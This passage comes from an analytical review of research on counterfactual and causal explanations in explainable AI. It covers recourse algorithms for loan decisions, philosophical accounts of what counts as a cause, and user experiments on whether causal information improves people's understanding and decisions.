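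Their own method, MINT (recourse through minimal interventions), is the second one missing from the review. It follows all three of Pearl's steps. For a man of 32 whom a model classed as a credit risk, the nearest counterfactual was being six years older. MINT recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which took 42 percent less effort by the researchers' measure. For 50 such people, actions based on ordinary counterfactuals required on average 39 percent more effort than MINT's when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. MINT was bound to require less effort, because it minimises the same measure over a set of actions that includes the alternatives. The size of the gap is more informative, but it depends on equations that the researchers estimated by linear regression.

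Checking bibliographies would have led Chou and colleagues to MINT, since the Recourse paper describes it as the most relevant earlier work.

Leaving both methods out could still be right if neither is model-agnostic. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) lists the access each method needs to the model it explains. Some need gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the inputs. A decision tree doesn't provide gradients.

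| Method | Causal knowledge needed | Infers the person's unobserved factors? | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | None | No | Gradients |
| MACE | None | No | Full |
| Mahajan and colleagues | Full or partial model | No | Gradients |
| MINT | Full model | Yes | Full |
| Recourse, individual approach | Graph | Yes | Gradients, or inputs and outputs |
| Recourse, group approach | Graph | No | Gradients, or inputs and outputs |

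If "model-agnostic" means that a method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, the slower version of Recourse, which tries a fixed list of actions one by one, qualifies. The versions of MINT and Mahajan and colleagues' method that the researchers tested do not. But the review included Wachter's method and MACE, which don't qualify either. MINT needs the same access as MACE and extends its code, so by the standard Chou and colleagues applied, it belongs in the review with a tick for causal grounding. Mahajan and colleagues' method belongs there too, but whether it deserves a tick depends on whether a method only has to use a structural causal model or must also follow all three steps. Requiring all three steps would disqualify half of Recourse.

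The claim that Recourse was the only algorithm with causal grounding is therefore wrong by the review's own standard. The broader claim that almost none of them has it still holds, because adding the other two methods would bring the total to three out of 27.

### Causal methods in 2025 and 2026

Structural causal models have since become the field's standard way of representing causality, according to *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026). Researchers have also extended causal explanations to images. Individual pixels have no useful causal relations, so *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses a causal model of concepts such as youth, grey hair and glasses. Setting "young" to false in that model makes grey hair and glasses more likely. The method then generates matching images and calculates the probability that the classifier would classify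 the person as old.

A loan applicant who follows advice to get a landline might be approved without becoming more likely to repay, while a better job might both get her approved and make her more likely to repay. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how a recommended action affects both the applicant's features and the real outcome, which changes the data that the lender's model has to predict. The paper gives conditions under which a lender can efficiently find a policy that remains stable despite these changes.

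That method still needs someone to supply the structural causal model, and the researchers leave it to future work to learn the graph or allow for uncertainty about it. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) addresses uncertainty about the graph, whereas Recourse (2020) assumed the graph was known.

### The five conditions for causability

The third research question in the review asks for the sufficient and necessary conditions for a system to promote causability. Chou and colleagues answer with five:

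| Condition | What it requires | Main support in the review |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | A formal theory of causation behind each explanation | Knowing causes and effects can help people understand a system |
| Counterfactual form | Explanations that say what would have changed the outcome | Research in cognitive science on how people judge causes |
| Human-centredness | Explanations suited to the user, who can help to shape them | Doctors and general users need different information |
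| Inference | A way to ask questions, such as how a patient's fever affects the explanation | Interaction can engage users and make a system more transparent |
| Semantic annotation | Domain knowledge attached to features, and explanations told as stories | Stories can make a system more believable |

Chou and colleagues call these properties "relevant and necessary" but don't argue that the five together are sufficient. No algorithm in the review meets all five. Recourse comes closest to meeting the first two, but its tests used simulated applicants, so they provide no evidence about anyone's understanding. The review also cites experiments by Zheng and colleagues in which causal information didn't improve the decisions of people who already knew the subject.

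The case for necessity is also weak. Causability is a property of a person's understanding, so a condition is necessary only if people can't reach the required understanding without it. Chou and colleagues report no test of this, and some of their evidence counts against it. The only causability-based framework they found, by Donghee Shin, had no formal theory of causation, yet Shin used the System Causability Scale to validate its explanations. The doctor also gave the top mark to the Framingham tool, a purely statistical method. Both results could reflect faults in the scale, but then the first condition would need support from a better measure, which the review doesn't offer.

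The first condition is easiest to defend when a system gives advice. As the applicant's second refusal shows, a system that recommends actions needs some account of their consequences, whether or not she understands the explanation. The condition on semantic annotation is the hardest to defend, because a believable story can be false. "Earn 10 more and you will get the loan" is believable, but following that advice in the expensive city leads to a score of 64.

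## How later research has answered the review

In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (2023), the philosopher Sam Baron set out to build on the review but ended up contradicting its abstract. He concludes that ordinary counterfactual explanations always give people some causal information about a model, though not always all of it.

Part of the disagreement comes from how Baron reads the review. He notes that Karimi, Mahajan and others had already used the formal tools of Pearl's theory, and he takes Chou and colleagues to be complaining only that nobody had used the theory's definition of a cause to check whether the features in a counterfactual explanation really are causes. This reading is generous, because the abstract of *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* says that the algorithms lack a "causal theoretical formalism", which is a point about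 the formal tools, and treats the matter as settled. But Baron's article does contain the check he describes, which is missing from the review.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Baron asks only about the model, for example whether an applicant's income led the lender's model to refuse her. He doesn't ask about the world, for example whether a higher income leads to higher savings. He also sets aside what the applicant has the power to change.

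His definition of a cause comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose account of causation is closely related to Pearl's. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability distribution when one holds all the other variables fixed at some value.

The applicant in the earlier loan example had an income of 40 and savings of 10, and scored 60 when she needed 70. Raising her income to 50 while leaving her savings at 10 gets her approved, so her income was a cause of the refusal. Her savings were also a cause, because raising them to 15 while leaving her income at 40 gets her approved too. Testing the model this way identifies both causes without a causal graph.

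Shmueli and colleagues compare causal inference with explainable AI, which helps explain why counterfactual explanations are so easy to generate. A medical researcher can't see what would have happened to the same patient without the drug. Researchers in causal inference therefore compare averages across groups, and must assume, for example, that no hidden factor influenced both who took the drug and who recovered. A model can process the same application twice, with and without a change. The main assumption behind a counterfactual explanation is that the model is fixed and always gives the same output for the same input.

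Shmueli and colleagues nevertheless label the relationship behind these explanations "correlation", which sounds like the review's criticism. They mean that the model learned its links between inputs and outcomes from past data, and that those links may not reflect causes in the world. Elsewhere they write that a counterfactual explanation describes "what causes the model" to make a prediction. They therefore draw the same distinction as Baron, between causes in the world and causes of the model's prediction, although they cite neither him nor the review.

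### What the explanations leave out

Baron proposes two tests. A type of explanation passes "basic causal certification" if it is guaranteed to give genuine causal information, and "complete causal certification" if it is guaranteed to give all the causes of the output. He argues that counterfactual explanations pass the basic test but fail the complete one.

They fail because the algorithms look for the nearest counterfactual. Baron imagines a model with two features, either of which would change the decision by itself, where one needs a smaller change than the other. The algorithm reports only the feature that needs the smaller change, though both are causes. Likewise, in the loan example, an algorithm using the MAD-scaled distance reports the applicant's income but not her savings. An algorithm that returns several counterfactuals might include both, but isn't guaranteed to.

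The omission may not matter much to someone who only wants the loan, but it matters more to someone who wants to contest the decision. Baron's example is Alex, who suspects that a bank refused him because of his race. A dishonest bank could choose a distance function that puts any change of race further away than any other change. The explanation would then never mention race, as long as some other change would also get Alex the loan.

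Even an honest bank could give Alex an explanation that conceals discrimination. Under the review's definition, a counterfactual is plausible only if immutable features stay the same, so an algorithm that gives only plausible counterfactuals can't report that a different race would have changed the decision. This restriction is sensible in an algorithm that gives advice, but Alex needs to know whether race affected the decision.

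Baron therefore recommends giving people both a searchable database of every cause of the decision and a list of the usual counterfactuals as practical advice. He acknowledges that compiling the database may not be computationally feasible. A model with 30 features has more than a billion groups of features that might jointly change a decision, and a program would have to try many values for each group.

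### Features that do nothing

The groups are necessary because changing a single feature is often not enough to change the decision. Baron treats a group of features as one variable. If changing that variable changes the decision, he calls each feature in the group part of a cause. In one of his examples, a bank would have approved an applicant, Sara, if she had earned 4,000 more and been married. He concludes that her income and marital status were both parts of a cause.

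Baron's definition doesn't require that both changes be needed, so a feature with no effect can count as part of a cause. Suppose the loan form asks for race but the lender's formula ignores it. Changing the applicant's race and raising her income to 50 gets her approved, so race counts as part of a cause along with income. The same is true of every other feature on the form, since each can be paired with income. The complete list for Alex would therefore include his race as part of a cause even if the bank never used it. Baron probably didn't intend this, because his sample list names one feature as a cause on its own and doesn't pair it with any of the others.

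*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) solves the problem by requiring the set of changed features to be minimal, so that no smaller set would have the same effect. Raising income to 50 is enough without changing race, so race is excluded.

However, the condition has to apply to particular changes, not to features in general. Suppose the lender secretly adds 5 points for white applicants, and the applicant isn't white. She would score 65 if only her race were changed to white, 65 if only her income were changed to 45, and 70 with both changes. Race is rightly part of a cause here, even though a larger rise in income would have been enough by itself.

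Taken literally, Woodward's definition would also work without any groups. It allows the other variables to be fixed at "some value", but Baron fixes them at their actual values. If the applicant's income is fixed at 45, changing only her race changes the biased lender's decision. With a lender that ignores race, changing it has no effect at any income. But race would also count as a cause for applicants so far below the threshold that it made no difference to them.

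How often counterfactuals include useless features in practice depends on the algorithm. An exact search for the nearest counterfactual, with a distance function that adds up the changes, would never change a feature that doesn't affect the decision, because this would add distance for no benefit. Proximity therefore excludes useless features as well as some causes. But programs don't always find the nearest counterfactual. In the benchmark by Moreira and colleagues, Wachter's method changed all 30 features of the breast cancer data. At least one of those changes must have affected the decision, so the explanation passes Baron's basic test, but a patient couldn't tell which changes mattered.

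### Explanations as a guide to action

Beckers focuses mainly on the world outside the model. He separates explanations of a model from explanations that guide action, and he finds three ways to understand a sentence like "you would have got the loan with a higher income". It could mean that everything else stays the same, that everything else changes as it normally would, or that some things stay the same while others change.

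In the version of the loan example where savings rise with income, the applicant needs 10 more in income if her savings stay the same, but only 6.25 more if they rise as they normally would. Causal methods such as Recourse are designed to give the second kind of figure, which is better advice, but Beckers points out that it can also mislead. An applicant told that a certain income is enough may stop worrying about her savings. If she earns 6.25 more and spends the 1.875 that would have gone into savings, she scores 66.25 and the lender refuses her again.

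Beckers proposes that the explanation also state which variables have to keep their present values and which ones nobody should interfere with. The applicant would hear that 6.25 more is enough as long as she keeps saving as she does now. He also proves that the three readings coincide if no input affects another, which many algorithms assume. His analysis requires perfect knowledge of how the world works and leaves out chance, so it clarifies what good advice would contain but doesn't give a lender a way to produce it.

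One of his examples also shows a limit to Baron's complete list. A company hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy rejects them. Billy rejects everyone who is religious, and Cindy rejects everyone who isn't. Changing a candidate's religion never changes the result, so no counterfactual explanation will mention it, and neither will a list of the inputs that can change the output. Yet Billy did reject the religious candidates because of their religion. Beckers's definition of "actual cause" covers this case because it follows the path through Billy's decision. Applying it to a model requires access to the steps between input and output, which model-agnostic methods don't have.

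### Whether causal information helps people

Baron counts people as understanding a decision only if they have true beliefs about its causes, which he distinguishes from feeling that they understand it. Experiments suggest that giving people true causal information does not always help.

The review cites *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020), in which people recruited online gave everyday advice. In one experiment, 1,718 people advised a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. The correct answer was to maintain a healthy diet, and the alternatives included a half-hour walk every weekend. Some participants also saw a text or a diagram about the causes of weight gain. In another experiment, 582 people advised a man with type 2 diabetes about an evening at a fast food restaurant, and some of them saw a diagram.

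Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, later gave 337 people four questions about health and money. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each case:

| Question and participants | No causal information | Text | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, general public (Zheng and colleagues) | 88.8 | 82.7 | 80.1 |
| Diabetes, people who don't have it (Zheng and colleagues) | 69.9 | not tested | 86.6 |
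| Diabetes, people with type 2 (Zheng and colleagues) | 61.5 | not tested | 50.0 |
| Four questions, general public (Kleinberg and colleagues) | 61.6 | 53.5 | 50.1 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information helps people who are new to a subject and harms those with experience. The benefit to newcomers and the harm on the weight question are well supported, since both appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiments with 1,000 new people. The evidence about people with diabetes is much weaker. Only 23 took part, and correct answers fell from 8 out of 13 to 5 out of 10, which could easily be chance.

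The repeat experiments also measured confidence. The diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident about the weight question from 83 to 70 percent. Among people without diabetes, it raised the share who were very confident about the diabetes question from 42 to 69 percent. New information may therefore make people who already have a view less confident.

Kleinberg and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, and many had used their own experience or preferences as well as the information provided. One chose exercise because a healthy diet was "the hardest thing to do", while another thought a healthy diet was one of the easier options. Participants who saw a diagram were more likely to be right if they said they had relied only on the information provided. Those who read a text were more likely to be wrong if they found that it partly matched their beliefs.

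The study was exploratory. The researchers chose two of the four questions because causal information had led to worse answers on them before, so the overall drop may not be typical. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been reasonable, since a student who knows she won't keep to a diet might do better with the walk.

None of these participants was trying to understand an AI system, but the results still matter for the review because people often did worse when given causal information. The results fit the view of Holzinger and colleagues that causability depends on the person as well as the explanation. They don't show that people can decide well without causal understanding, since those who saw no diagram probably had their own ideas about what causes weight gain.

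The results also raise a practical problem for Baron's complete list of causes. Kleinberg and colleagues describe earlier research in which narrowly targeted causal information improved decisions and extra information made them worse. A searchable database might avoid this problem if people looked up only what they needed, but Alex would have to know what to search for.

### "If" against "because"

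Researchers who developed counterfactual algorithms rarely tested them on people. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a 2021 survey of 117 papers by Mark Keane and colleagues, which found that only 21 percent included any test with users. About 7 percent tested the specific properties of the proposed method. Claims that people prefer near, sparse or varied counterfactuals were therefore mostly guesses when Chou and colleagues wrote their review.

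Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 127 people and a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. One group also saw a counterfactual explanation, for example that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit. Another saw a causal explanation, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only that John was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without any help. These are the averages, with accuracy covering both sets of cases:

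| Group | Correct predictions (%) | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6 | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4 | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 59.0 | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group was reliably more accurate than the control group, but only by 4.6 percentage points, and guessing would have got about half the answers right. The causal group didn't differ reliably from either. Satisfaction and trust were clearly higher with counterfactual than with causal explanations, so people's ratings exaggerated a difference that barely showed in their predictions. Questionnaires that measure causability, such as the System Causability Scale, could mislead researchers in the same way.

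The type of feature also mattered. People predicted the app's answers better when they considered gender or whether the drinker had eaten than when they considered weight, drinking time or number of drinks. They improved with practice only on gender and eating. A loan explanation based on income and savings may therefore be harder to learn from than one based on yes-or-no features. The review's five properties don't take this difference into account.

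The two explanations also differed in content. People can infer roughly where the limit is from "3 units instead of 4", but not from "because he drank 4 units". Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, matched the explanations more closely by using phrases such as "more units" and "few units". They also relabelled the alcohol cases as decisions about whether chemicals were safe to handle, to compare a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one using the same numbers.

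In Celar and Byrne's first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. Accuracy was 66 percent for alcohol and 56 percent for chemicals. The higher score for alcohol doesn't conflict with the finding that causal information can harm people who know a subject, because the experiment had no group without explanations and the score may reflect what people already knew.

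In the second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Overall, their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations. These worked better for cases that were under the limit or safe, but causal explanations worked better for cases that were over the limit or unsafe. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation has more effect when it mentions the bad outcome. A refused loan is a bad outcome, so an applicant might learn more about the lender from "we refused you because your income was low" than from "we would have approved you with a higher income". However, nobody in these experiments was seeking advice on how to change a decision, and the counterfactual is more useful for that.

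In these experiments, a "causal explanation" is a sentence with "because" in it. The "if" and "because" sentences described the same cases and came from the same formula, without a structural causal model. The experiments therefore compare two wordings of an explanation. They can't show whether people would understand more if the algorithm had causal grounding, which the review's argument depends on.

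Celar and Byrne also tested an app that gave the wrong answer, with a matching explanation, in every case. Two further groups, of 184 and 186 people, found its explanations less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, and their judgements matched the app's less often for alcohol. Most people know that ten drinks on an empty stomach will put someone over the limit, but the participants had no similar knowledge to help them notice when the app was wrong about a chemical.
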